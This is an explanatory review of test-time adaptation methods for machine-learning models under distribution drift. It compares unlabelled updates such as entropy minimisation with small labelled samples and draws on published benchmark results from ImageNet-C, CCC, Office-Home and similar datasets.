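# Combining unlabelled test-time updates with a small labelled sample under distribution drift

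## What does drift change, and what can labelled and unlabelled data reveal?

Distribution drift is a change in the data a machine-learning model receives after it goes into use. For example, a model that reads medical scans may be moved to a hospital with different patients, or a driving system trained in clear weather may be used in fog. Accuracy usually falls. Operators can update the model using only the new unlabelled inputs, which cost nothing to collect, or they can have people label some of the inputs and train the model on those labels. They can also do both, and researchers have studied this combination mostly on image classifiers.

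The source model is the model as it was after its first training, and the source data are the labelled examples it learnt from. The target stream is the inputs that arrive after deployment, usually in batches. Test-time adaptation means updating the model on that stream while it makes predictions, usually without labels. Active test-time adaptation, a setting that Gui, Li and Ji proposed in *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), lets the procedure request the true labels of a few chosen inputs, up to a fixed budget. Budgets are small because people must supply the labels, which takes time and money.

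### Three kinds of drift

Write x for an input and y for its correct label. The data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting a given input together with a given label. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define drift as any change in that joint distribution from one moment to the next. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

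Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, while P(y | x), the correct label for a given input, stays the same. Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of each class, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct label. Terminology varies. Lu, Liu and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, whereas *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, uses it only for changes in P(y | x).

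Covariate shift can hurt a model's performance even though the correct answer for each input stays the same. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026) explain in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* that real models are accurate only near their training data, and the shift moves inputs away from it. A model that predicted correctly over the whole input space would be unaffected.

Label shift also causes errors, because it changes the best prediction for an ambiguous input. Suppose a shadow appears on 40% of diseased scans and 20% of healthy ones. In a balanced collection, two-thirds of the scans with the shadow are diseased. In a clinic where 90% of scans come from diseased patients, about 95% of the scans with the shadow are diseased.

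Unlabelled scans are enough to detect a change in the share of diseased scans. If the source model flags 90% of diseased scans and 20% of healthy ones, and it flags 83% of the new scans, the diseased share q satisfies 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.83, so q = 0.9. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on toxicity moderation, cites Black Box Shift Estimation, which uses this principle and needs no target labels. The calculation works only if diseased and healthy scans look as they did in the source data. If the clinic also has a blurrier scanner, the 90% and 20% rates no longer hold and the estimate is wrong.

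### Fog, and a rewritten policy

Fog makes a camera's images paler and flatter, and we can measure that change without labels by comparing new images with old ones. The correct label for a bus is the same in fog, so this is covariate shift. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses clear-weather driving followed by fog or snow as its example of covariate shift. The survey also notes that the methods it covers predominantly address this kind of shift, so most of the published gains come from drift that unlabelled inputs can reveal.

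Content moderation supplies the opposite case. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, collected 50,000 public posts from the platform RedNotes, and 20 expert moderators graded them on a four-level scale for hostility between men and women. The team then revised the policy with four exemptions, for posts that:

- express non-hostile feelings, such as missing someone;
- promote constructive views;
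- give legal or risk-prevention information without tying it to public controversies;
- discuss one individual factually.

The posts were real, but industry experts simulated the revision. It changed the correct labels of 10,000 posts but left their text and pictures unchanged. A fine-tuned language model's precision (the share of its verdicts for a class that are right) fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall (the share of a class that it finds) fell from 76.6% to 65.6%, both averaged over the four levels.

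The unlabelled posts could not have revealed this, because they are identical before and after the revision. Any statistic that depends on the posts alone therefore takes the same value under both policies. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports this limit in practice, finding that every one of its label-free warning measures changed by exactly zero under pure concept shift. An update that sharpened the model's own predictions on these posts would only reinforce the old policy.

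A few labels are usually enough to detect the change. One post in five has a new grade, so a random sample of ten regraded posts will include at least one changed grade about nine times in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Working out the four exemptions from the grades takes many more labelled posts.

Outside such constructed cases, the inputs and the rule often change together, as when new slang appears in the same month as a new guideline. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a label-free detector can pick up such a mixture because the inputs have changed, but detecting the change does not reveal the new correct answers.

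### Which part of the network breaks

A neural classifier has two parts. The representation consists of the layers that turn an input into internal features, which are a list of numbers. Similar inputs should have similar features. The classifier head is the last layer, which turns those features into one score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

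Fog mainly affects the representation. It moves the features of a bus to a region where the head has not seen buses, so the head misclassifies them. With the rewritten policy, the main problem is in the head, since the features may still separate one sort of post from another while the verdict for each sort is out of date. That holds only if the features capture the distinctions the new policy depends on. If the old policy never required the model to tell a remark about one man from a remark about men in general, the representation may have to change as well. Label shift requires the smallest change to the network, because adding a separate constant to each class score can correct it.

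Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this account in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They trained networks on source data, then retrained one block of layers at a time on a small labelled target set, keeping the rest frozen. Retraining the first block worked best on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted images in ten classes, it beat retraining the whole network by almost 3% on average. When the classes kept their names but their members changed, for example when "vegetables" covered different vegetables, retraining a middle block worked best. Retraining the last layer worked best on CIFAR-Flip, which keeps every image but reverses the numbering of the ten classes.

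The best block to retrain is only indirect evidence of which block drift disturbed, because freezing most of a network also limits overfitting when labels are few. But the best block varied with the type of shift, which protection from overfitting alone would not explain.

### Losses, and what a label adds

Training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the current predictions are. One gradient step computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

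θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Labelled and unlabelled updates both take this form but use different losses.

The usual loss for a labelled example is cross-entropy, −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gave to the correct class. Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p summed over the classes, measures how spread out the prediction is and needs no label. Entropy minimisation lowers H, which makes the model's predictions more confident.

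Suppose the model is given an image of a vehicle in fog and outputs bus 0.7, lorry 0.2, tram 0.1. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80, where an even three-way split would give 1.10 and complete certainty would give 0. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if a person labels the image "bus" and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if they label it "lorry".

The table gives the push that each loss exerts on the three class scores, in units of the learning rate.

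| Loss | Bus | Lorry | Tram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, no label | +0.31 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Cross-entropy, label "bus" | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Cross-entropy, label "lorry" | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.10 |

An unlabelled entropy update has nearly the same effect as a labelled update when the model's initial prediction is correct, but pushes the model in the opposite direction when the prediction is wrong. The entropy update is computed without the label, so it doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct.

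Pseudo-labelling is closely related to entropy minimisation. It treats the model's top prediction as if it were the true label, so both methods train the model on its own predictions. A self-supervised objective instead takes its targets from the input, for example by hiding part of an image and training the model to restore it, or by rotating the image and training the model to predict the angle. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish self-supervised learning from semi-supervised learning, which adds a loss on unlabelled data to a loss on labelled data. Both are abbreviated "SSL", so a claim that "SSL helps" may refer to either.

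### Test sets and protocols

This research uses the same few image collections repeatedly. The source data for the first four below are ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

- ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 kinds of synthetic damage, fog among them, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity, of which adaptation studies usually take the worst, level 5.
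- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 paintings, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes it.
- ImageNet-K, whose usual name is ImageNet-Sketch, holds sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A holds unaltered photographs that its makers chose because a standard 50-layer network, ResNet-50, got them wrong.
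- PACS shows seven classes as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- VLCS pools photographs of five classes from four older collections.
- Office-Home shows 65 kinds of everyday object as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.

With the last three, one style or collection usually serves as the source and the others form the stream. For instance, Gui and colleagues use the PACS photographs as the source and stream the paintings, then the cartoons, then the sketches.

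Severity 5 is a somewhat suspect test. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image representations, leaves it out because the damage often hides the object. If fog hides a bus, the image no longer contains the evidence for its label, and no adaptation can restore it.

Both the images and their order affect how well a model adapts. In the continual protocol, introduced by *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), the model sees the corruptions one after another in a fixed order, typically with 5,000 images of each on ImageNet-C, and keeps all its updates. In the reset protocol, it returns to the source model whenever a new corruption begins. Resetting stops early mistakes from accumulating, but it requires a signal each time conditions change, which is seldom available in a real stream.

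Wang and Ding (2025), in *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, ran both protocols with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Their error rates (in per cent) for TENT, a well-known entropy-minimisation method, show how much its performance depends on the protocol.

| | All 15 corruptions | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, no update | 82.0 | 75.6 |
| TENT, continual protocol | 70.9 | 68.4 |
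| TENT, reset protocol | 56.9 | 42.4 |

The last two rows use the same method, network and corruptions. Both protocols give 70.8% on Gaussian noise, the first corruption, as they must. On fog, the tenth, the model that was never reset is 26 points worse.

Readers also have to check whether a result is an error rate or an accuracy. Wang and Ding report error on the ImageNet sets and accuracy on PACS, and Gui and colleagues report accuracy. Error and accuracy add up to 100%, so 70.9% error is 29.1% accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich's mean corruption error averages over severities and divides by the errors of an older network, AlexNet, so it is neither a plain error rate nor an accuracy.

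### The four conditions

Wang and Ding write the combined update as a weighted sum, γ₁ times the cross-entropy on the labelled inputs plus γ₂ times the entropy on the unlabelled inputs. Switching each weight on or off gives the four conditions a clean test would compare: no update, unlabelled only, labelled only, and both. All four need the same stream in the same order, the same protocol and equally careful tuning, and the two conditions with labels need the same labelled inputs. The labelled-only condition must also exclude hidden unlabelled updates, such as recomputing the network's internal averages on each new batch.

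Combining the two updates can give the highest accuracy even when their benefits partly overlap. Suppose accuracy is 40% with no update, 50% with unlabelled data, 55% with labels and 60% with both. Using both gains 20 points, less than the 25 points the separate gains add up to, so the benefits overlap. The updates would be reinforcing each other if using both gave 70%, whereas at 53% the unlabelled update would be undoing some of what the model learned from the labels.

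Published comparisons often omit a baseline that uses labels alone. In Wang and Ding's main ImageNet-C table, under the continual protocol, the source model errs on 82.0% of images, TENT on 70.9%, and a baseline that combines one randomly chosen label per batch of 64 with entropy minimisation on 60.6%. Without a labels-only row, readers cannot tell from the table whether the entropy term helped. The 10.3-point gap between TENT and the labelled baseline also doesn't isolate the value of the labels, because TENT minimises entropy on every prediction and the baseline does so only on confident ones. ETA, a label-free method that also filters for confidence, had an error of 56.9%, lower than the labelled baseline.

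## How does a model update itself without labels, and when does that fail?

TENT and ETA both minimise entropy, but Wang and Ding measured very different errors for them. How well an unlabelled update works therefore depends on where its training signal comes from, which inputs it uses, and how much of the network it changes.

### Test-time training

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, proposed a method that begins before deployment. Their network has the shape of a Y. The stem computes the representation. One branch classifies the image, and the other solves a self-supervised task: a program turns the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the branch predicts the angle. On source data, the method trains all three parts on the sum of two losses:

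l_m(x, y; θ_e, θ_m) + l_s(x; θ_e, θ_s)

Here θ_e stands for the shared layers, θ_m for the classification branch and θ_s for the rotation branch. The rotation loss l_s, unlike the classification loss l_m, does not need the label y.

After deployment only l_s is available. For each new image, the method proceeds as follows:

1. It makes a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image.
2. It takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, changing only the shared layers.
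3. It classifies the image with the new shared layers and the old classification branch.
4. It discards the changes and returns to the trained network.

An online version skips the fourth step and takes one gradient step per image, so what it learns from one image carries over to the next.

This update learns a representation by changing the features, without using the model's class predictions. Features that are better for predicting rotation may not be better for classification. Sun and colleagues prove for a simple convex model that the update helps when the gradients of the rotation and classification losses are correlated.

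The experiments include a control network with the same joint training but no updates after deployment. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the online version often beat this control by more than 10% and never did worse by more than 0.2%, so the gain comes from the test-time updates and not only from the extra training task. On ImageNet-C, the online version's accuracy was still rising after 50,000 images of one corruption. Each stream held a single kind of shift, though, so the experiments do not cover a shift that keeps changing.

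A test on video frames shows how much the choice of task matters. Across seven classes, joint training alone reached 42.4% accuracy and the online version 45.4%. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 22.4% on dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships, but stayed at 70.2% on aeroplanes. Sun and colleagues note that the rotation task is more meaningful for dogs and ships than for aeroplanes. However, some of the classes seem to be tiny, since six and seven correct out of nine would give exactly the two ship figures.

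### Entropy minimisation and the normalisation layers

Test-time training requires control over the model's training on the source data, which the operator of a bought or downloaded model does not have. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) presents TENT, a method designed for that situation, which needs only the trained classifier and the target stream.

TENT changes nothing but the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each channel of the features, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learnt scale γ and shift β:

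x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, x′ = γx̄ + β

The source model uses values of μ and σ from its source data, while TENT recomputes both from each target batch. If fog shifts a channel's average in every image, the new μ shifts with it, and subtracting μ cancels the change. TENT then takes one gradient step on γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters, to reduce the average entropy of its predictions over the batch. This step comes after the prediction, so it first affects the next batch.

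Recomputing μ and σ accounts for most of TENT's gain on CIFAR-10-C. At the highest severity, it cut the source model's error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and the entropy steps cut it further to 14.3%. So 23.5 of the 26.5 points came from a correction that involves no loss. The entropy steps mattered more on ImageNet-C, where they cut the error from 49.9% to 44.0%, averaged over all severities. Comparing TENT with an unadapted source model therefore overstates what entropy minimisation contributes.

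TENT also made the model worse in one experiment in the original paper, where the source data were handwritten digits (MNIST) and the target data were photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The source model misclassified 71.3% of the target images, and TENT raised that to 79.8%. A method that trained on rotation and position tasks using source and target data together had an error rate of 38.7%.

### One entropy step by hand

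Take a classifier with two classes, A and B, and a single score s. The probability of A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the correct class is B but the model gives A a probability of 0.6, so s = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

The entropy is H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the score is

dH/ds = −s · p(1 − p) = −0.405 × 0.24 = −0.097

With a gradient step of size 1, the score rises to 0.405 + 0.097 = 0.503, and the probability of the wrong answer, A, rises from 0.60 to 0.62. Ten such steps raise that probability to 0.90. The gradient, and so each step, grows until p reaches about 0.82. One labelled step of the same size would have lowered the probability of A to 0.45 and corrected the prediction.

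In a real network the score depends on parameters that all inputs share, so a step for one image also changes the predictions for others. If most predictions in a batch are right, the step mostly strengthens correct answers, and some wrong ones become correct. When 71% are wrong, as on the house numbers, the step mostly strengthens wrong answers and can make correct ones wrong.

Sharing parameters across a batch also gives some protection against a trivial solution. The entropy of a single prediction falls to zero if all the probability goes to the top class, so Wang and colleagues optimise over a batch. The protection is partial, because a network that answers "bus" with full certainty for every image has zero entropy on every batch, the same loss as a classifier that is certain and always correct.

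### Filters and averaged teachers

ETA tries to keep bad inputs out of the entropy step. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, first tested whether all inputs are equally useful. They adapted a ResNet-50 on different shares of a noisy ImageNet-C set, sorted by entropy, and found that low-entropy images helped most and that adding very high-entropy ones lowered accuracy. ETA therefore uses two filters:

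- It skips any input whose entropy exceeds a threshold, and gives more weight to the remaining inputs the lower their entropy is.
- It keeps a running average of its past predictions and skips inputs whose prediction is too similar to that average, since they would add nearly the same gradient again.

ETA skips inputs whose entropy is above a threshold, usually 40% of the maximum. The input in the worked example has 97% of the maximum, so ETA would skip it. But if the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95, the entropy is only 29% of the maximum, and ETA would train on that input with extra weight.

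A fixed entropy threshold also excludes inputs that could help. Yi, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *POEM* that some images start above the threshold but drop below it after a model update. The pseudo-labels of these images were much more accurate than those of other images in the same entropy range, so entropy alone doesn't reliably identify correct predictions. Their method repeats the selection after each update and adds a second trainable copy of the upper layers. It averaged 49.0% accuracy with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, compared with 44.7% for EATA (ETA with a penalty on changes to important weights) and 41.0% for TENT.

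SAR, another method based on TENT, drops inputs that produce very large gradients. It also looks for a flat region of the entropy loss by minimising the highest entropy within a small distance of the current parameters, as Liang and colleagues describe. A slightly wrong update then does less damage because the loss barely changes nearby.

CoTTA, the method that *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* proposed, uses two copies of the network. The student learns by gradient descent to match the predictions of the teacher. The teacher changes only by slow averaging:

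θ_teacher ← β θ_teacher + (1 − β) θ_student, with β = 0.999

CoTTA's teacher is an average over many versions of the student, which is meant to make fewer erratic mistakes than the latest version. According to Maharana and colleagues, when the source model has low confidence in an image, the teacher also averages its predictions over several altered copies of the image. At each step, CoTTA resets a small random share of the student's weights to their source values.

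| Method | Training signal | What changes | Learns a representation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Rotation angle, known from the input | Shared layers | Yes, by a self-supervised objective |
| TENT, ETA, SAR | The model's own uncertainty | Scales and shifts in normalisation layers | No, the update sharpens predictions |
| CoTTA | The teacher's predictions | All weights | Only indirectly: features change to fit pseudo-labels |

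Some papers call CoTTA's loss self-supervised because nobody supplies a label. Its targets are still guesses about the class, so a wrong guess can teach the student the wrong class. Rotation prediction avoids wrong targets because the method rotates the image itself and therefore knows the correct angle.

### The same methods with and without resets

Wang and Ding put CoTTA, SAR and ETA through the same ImageNet-C comparison as TENT. The table gives the average error in per cent.

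| | Reset protocol | Continual protocol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0 | 82.0 | 0 |
| TENT | 56.9 | 70.9 | 14.0 |
| CoTTA | 61.5 | 69.8 | 8.3 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 60.7 | 4.5 |
| ETA | 52.0 | 56.9 | 4.9 |

All four methods beat the source model on average under both protocols, though all four do worse without resets. Adapting can still increase the error on individual corruptions. On images with altered brightness, the source model's error is 41.1%. TENT lowers it to 32.7% when it starts fresh, but raises it to 56.0% when it has already adapted to ten other corruptions. CoTTA's error on the same images is 62.3% under the continual protocol.

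Keeping the updates helps early in the sequence, which opens with three kinds of noise. On the second, shot noise, the TENT model that kept its updates misclassifies 63.9% of images and the reset one 69.0%, presumably because adapting to one kind of noise helps with the next. The advantage disappears at the fourth corruption, a blur. CoTTA keeps its advantage for two corruptions longer, which fits its slower averaging.

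The usual explanation for the later losses is error accumulation. The model trains on its own wrong predictions, gives more wrong predictions as a result, and trains on those too. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, write each change of the weights as a sum of two parts:

θ_n = θ_(n−1) + d_n + ε_n

Here d_n is the step that the true labels would have produced, and ε_n is the error that wrong pseudo-labels add. This error grows because the model produces each new pseudo-label using weights that earlier errors have already changed. If ε_n were random noise of constant size, much of it would cancel out over time.

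The ImageNet-C table alone does not prove this account, because a model tuned to noise might be a poor starting point for blur even without any build-up of errors. Repeating the sequence of 15 corruptions can distinguish the two explanations. If a poor starting point were the whole problem, accuracy on the tenth pass would match accuracy on the second, but if errors accumulate, it keeps falling.

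### Longer streams

Sójka and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-C sequence 20 times. They also used CCC (Continually Changing Corruptions), a long stream in which one type of corruption gradually replaces another. This table gives accuracy, so higher is better.

| | ImageNet-C × 20, batches of 64 | CCC, batches of 64 | ImageNet-C × 20, batches of 10 | CCC, batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 16.8 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
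| TENT | 11.1 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| SAR | 39.9 | 22.3 | 30.6 | 20.3 |
| EATA | 43.3 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| CoTTA | 52.8 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 17.3 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 35.4 | 26.3 | 27.6 | 25.7 |
| Full reset at fixed intervals | 41.7 | 37.0 | 34.3 | 28.1 |

TENT ends up worse than the source model in every column. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes the end state, model collapse, in which the network predicts the same few classes for all inputs. Collapse is the trivial solution of the entropy loss, and the network reaches it slowly.

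CoTTA has both the best result in the table and some of the worst. Sójka and colleagues calculate why its teacher is weak. After n steps, the source weights make up βⁿ of the teacher. One pass through ImageNet-C in batches of 64 takes nearly 1,200 steps, which leaves about 30%. After 20 passes practically nothing remains, and the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, with their errors. Averaging slows the buildup of errors but does not stop it. Even where CoTTA scored 52.8%, the share of images that the source model got right and the adapted model got wrong rose with every pass. A slower teacher, with β = 0.9999, did better than a frozen one over 20 passes but fell well behind it over 100. This contradicts the common view, which Sójka and colleagues trace to the survey by Maharana and colleagues, that the teacher inherently prevents collapse.

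Their own fix is to set β = 1, which keeps the teacher at the source weights permanently. The student can still learn because it and the teacher receive differently altered copies of each image. The frozen teacher's errors stay the same size instead of compounding. Of 40 long runs of four methods with averaged teachers, 21 ended at least one point below the source model, compared with three when the teachers were frozen.

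Sójka and colleagues also tested the training losses without CoTTA's other safeguards. One was a self-supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of two altered views of the same image and pushes apart the features of different images. With an averaged teacher, its accuracy fell from 35.5% on one pass through ImageNet-C to 22.1% over 20 passes, and was 5.8% on CCC. With a frozen teacher, it reached 36.9% and 31.8%. So a self-supervised objective can also degrade a model when the teacher keeps changing. A likely reason is that the loss updates only the representation, so the features drift away from the fixed classifier head.

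Freezing the teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy by 17.4 points on the repeated ImageNet-C stream with batches of 64, because the student can't move far from the source model. Even with a frozen teacher, the student's accuracy fell to 17.3%, just below the source model's, when the learning rate was 50 times the normal one.

Another way to limit the damage is to reset the model. Resetting the whole model at fixed intervals erases what it has usefully learned along with its errors, and Lim and colleagues show that accuracy drops sharply after each reset. Their method measures how concentrated the model's predictions are on a few classes. When the concentration exceeds its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and more of them when the excess is larger. The correlation between concentration and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88 on the hardest version of CCC, where the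 full method improved on the best earlier one by 44%. However, a stream that really does contain only a few classes would also trigger resets.

The methods that avoid collapse on CCC all tie the model to the source model, through a frozen teacher, a weight penalty or resets. This prevents collapse over the lengths tested, but it does not make the pseudo-labels correct, and these methods do not always beat simpler corrections. On CIFAR-10-C repeated 20 times, EATA reached 61.6% accuracy, while recomputing the normalisation statistics without any learning reached 79.1%.

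Some streams do not lead to collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) describes a run of 256 batches through six CIFAR-10-C corruptions without resets. When two of the corruptions returned after 160 batches of others, TENT's accuracy had risen slightly, from 74.4% to 76.4% on Gaussian noise and from 86.5% to 86.7% on motion blur. EATA's accuracy had not changed. However, the run was short. On ImageNet-C, TENT first falls behind a copy that is reset after roughly 240 batches, and the CIFAR-10-C stream on which Sójka and colleagues saw TENT drop to 20.1% was far longer. Together, these results suggest that a short test is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a deployment that lasts months.

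The problem also exists outside image classification. *CTTA-T* (2025), a study of text understanding, found that CoTTA, SAR and the other baselines all lost accuracy on long sequences of hard tasks, and attributed this to noisy pseudo-labels.

Collapse can also happen within a single corruption, where the reset protocol does not help. Yi and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes μ and σ from each image separately. On fog, TENT reduced its accuracy from 34.0% to 2.0%. POEM reached 58.5% on the same images, but fell to 1.5% when they arrived one at a time.

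### Models pretrained by self-supervision

The source models discussed so far learnt from labels, but many current image models learn their representation from unlabelled images. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models*, Han, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same updates work on three of these models, DINO, MoCo and iBOT. They gave each model a classifier that averages the features of the labelled source images in each class, then assigns a new image to the class whose average is most similar to the image's features.

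The table gives errors on ImageNet-C under the continual protocol. All the models are vision transformers of the same size. AWS is the method Han and colleagues propose.

| Pretraining | No update | TENT | CoTTA | SAR | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 55.8 | 51.0 | 54.8 | 45.2 | 39.4 |
| DINO | 69.2 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 66.6 | 53.0 |
| MoCo | 76.5 | 76.6 | 78.2 | 75.4 | 69.5 |
| iBOT | 68.0 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 67.1 | 48.1 |

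TENT and CoTTA barely help the self-supervised models and sometimes hurt them. Han and colleagues found that, at the same entropy, these models have a higher loss on the true labels than the model pretrained with labels. Their confidence is a poorer sign of correctness, so sharpening their predictions reinforces more wrong answers. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the self-supervised models also start with lower accuracy on clean ImageNet images (60% to 66%, against 84%), and a weaker classifier would produce worse pseudo-labels however it was pretrained.

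AWS combines a contrastive loss that reshapes the features, a second loss that keeps them close to those of the original model, and a third that makes the original and adapted models learn from each other's predictions. On the model pretrained with labels, the contrastive loss alone cut the error from 55.8% to 43.4%, a larger reduction than TENT, CoTTA or SAR achieved. The contrastive loss is not purely self-supervised, because it uses the model's top few guesses for each image as pseudo-labels. It treats two images as similar if their guesses overlap and ignores doubtful pairs, so the pseudo-labels don't need to be as accurate as they would for training on the single top guess.

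### Uneven and noisy streams

Most of these tests shuffle the images, so each batch holds a fair mixture of classes. In real streams, classes often arrive unevenly, and a batch full of one class distorts the recomputed μ and σ. A common remedy is to adapt on a small memory of past inputs instead of the current batch.

*GoTTA be Diverse* (Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues, 2026) separated the choice of memory from the choice of update. In its results, having a memory mattered much more than the exact rule for choosing which images to keep. On an uneven CIFAR-10-C stream, the source model had 56.5% accuracy, and recomputing the statistics from each raw batch cut this to 24.8%. Keeping the 32 most recent images in memory raised accuracy to 72.6%. The paper's own policy, which balances the pseudo-labels and rejects images too similar to stored ones, reached 76.1% with the same memory size. With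 64 images, the two policies were almost equal (76.1% and 76.5%), and on ImageNet-C a random memory of 64 images did slightly better than the diverse one.

The memory restored the accuracy of the simplest update but not of the entropy methods. TENT, EATA, SAR and CoTTA stayed below 25% accuracy with every policy, less than half that of the source model. EATA and SAR hardly moved from 23%, which suggests they still normalised each test batch by its own skewed statistics during prediction. If so, no choice of training inputs could have helped them.

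Streams can also contain inputs that don't belong there. In *Beyond Clean Data*, Wang, Wang and Gao (2026) studied motion-sensor recordings of activities such as walking and sitting, and signals from machines with and without faults. They filled half of each batch with contamination, such as random noise, signals from an unrelated dataset, or inputs built to disrupt adaptation, and measured performance only on the clean half. In the cases they examined, contamination raised the error rate of the pseudo-labels.

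Their remedy is a loss that pulls together inputs whose features are already close, without assigning any input to a class. The pull is stronger for inputs on which the model is confident, and a small repulsion keeps all the features from merging into one point. When they put this loss into ACCUP, an existing method for time series, macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally) rose from 83.9 to 84.8 on the activity data and from 80.3 to 93.0 on the machine data, averaged over five kinds of contamination.

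The loss still relies on the model's confidence to decide which inputs to trust, so it weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. The gain on the activity data is also small, and under deliberate attack the original ACCUP did slightly better there (87.0 against 86.5). The published tables compare the methods with one another but not with the source model without updates, so they do not show how many of these updates improved on the source model.

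## How much do a few labels add to unlabelled updates?

Unlabelled methods fail mainly because they train on their own mistakes, which true labels can correct. Researchers have either labelled a few images of each class before deployment or had the method select images for labelling while the stream is running. Few of the experiments ran all four conditions (no update, unlabelled only, labelled only, both), and labelled only is most often missing.

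### Labels collected before deployment

Luo, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Test Time Adaptation with Few-shot Guidance*, took a ResNet-50 trained on every style in a collection except one and used the remaining style as the target. The method needs people to label 5 to 16 target images per class before the stream begins. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes and an average of about 3,900 images per style, that is 325 to 1,040 labels.

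The method has two stages. The first fine-tunes the source model on the labelled images with cross-entropy. To limit overfitting, it also creates new training examples by mixing the feature statistics of two labelled images, i and j:

f′ = γ_mix (f_i − μ_i)/σ_i + β_mix

γ_mix = λσ_i + (1 − λ)σ_j, β_mix = λμ_i + (1 − λ)μ_j

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a feature channel within one image, and λ sets the mixing proportions. These statistics capture much of an image's style, so the new example keeps the content and label of image i but blends the styles of both images.

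The second stage runs on the unlabelled stream. For each batch, the method does the following:

1. It gives every image a pseudo-label and keeps a fixed share of the batch, the images with the lowest entropy.
2. It compares the features of each remaining image with a prototype for every class. A prototype starts as the average features of that class's labelled images and moves gradually towards the features of confident stream images.
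3. It drops any image for which the classifier and the nearest prototype disagree.
4. It trains the model on the pseudo-labels of the images that are left.

This stage is pseudo-labelling, and it has no self-supervised objective. It also uses the labelled images a second time, through the prototypes.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. TSD is a label-free method that trains on the model's confident predictions. DomainNet contains 586,575 images of 345 classes in six styles.

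| | Office-Home | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 67.4 | 84.5 | 45.2 |
| TENT | 68.0 | 87.4 | 44.7 |
| TSD | 68.7 | 89.4 | 47.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then TENT | 73.2 | 88.2 | 45.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then TSD | 73.8 | 89.8 | 48.5 |
| Both stages of the new method | 76.5 | 91.4 | 51.6 |

Fine-tuning before TENT adds 5.2 points on Office-Home but less than one point on PACS and DomainNet, and TSD follows the same pattern. Within Office-Home, the full method helps most on the styles where the source model is weakest, gaining more than 12 points over it on art and clip art but less than 5 on ordinary photographs.

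The comparison has no row for fine-tuning alone, so it does not show whether TENT helped the fine-tuned model, but other results from the same experiments allow an estimate. Luo and colleagues credit the first stage with 6.6 points on Office-Home, which puts the model at about 74.0% before any unlabelled update. Leaving out the mixing of feature statistics lowered the full method's accuracy by 0.4 points, so plain fine-tuning should reach about 73.6%, slightly more than fine-tuning followed by TENT. On this estimate, TENT added nothing once the model had learnt from the labels, and TSD added about 0.2 points.

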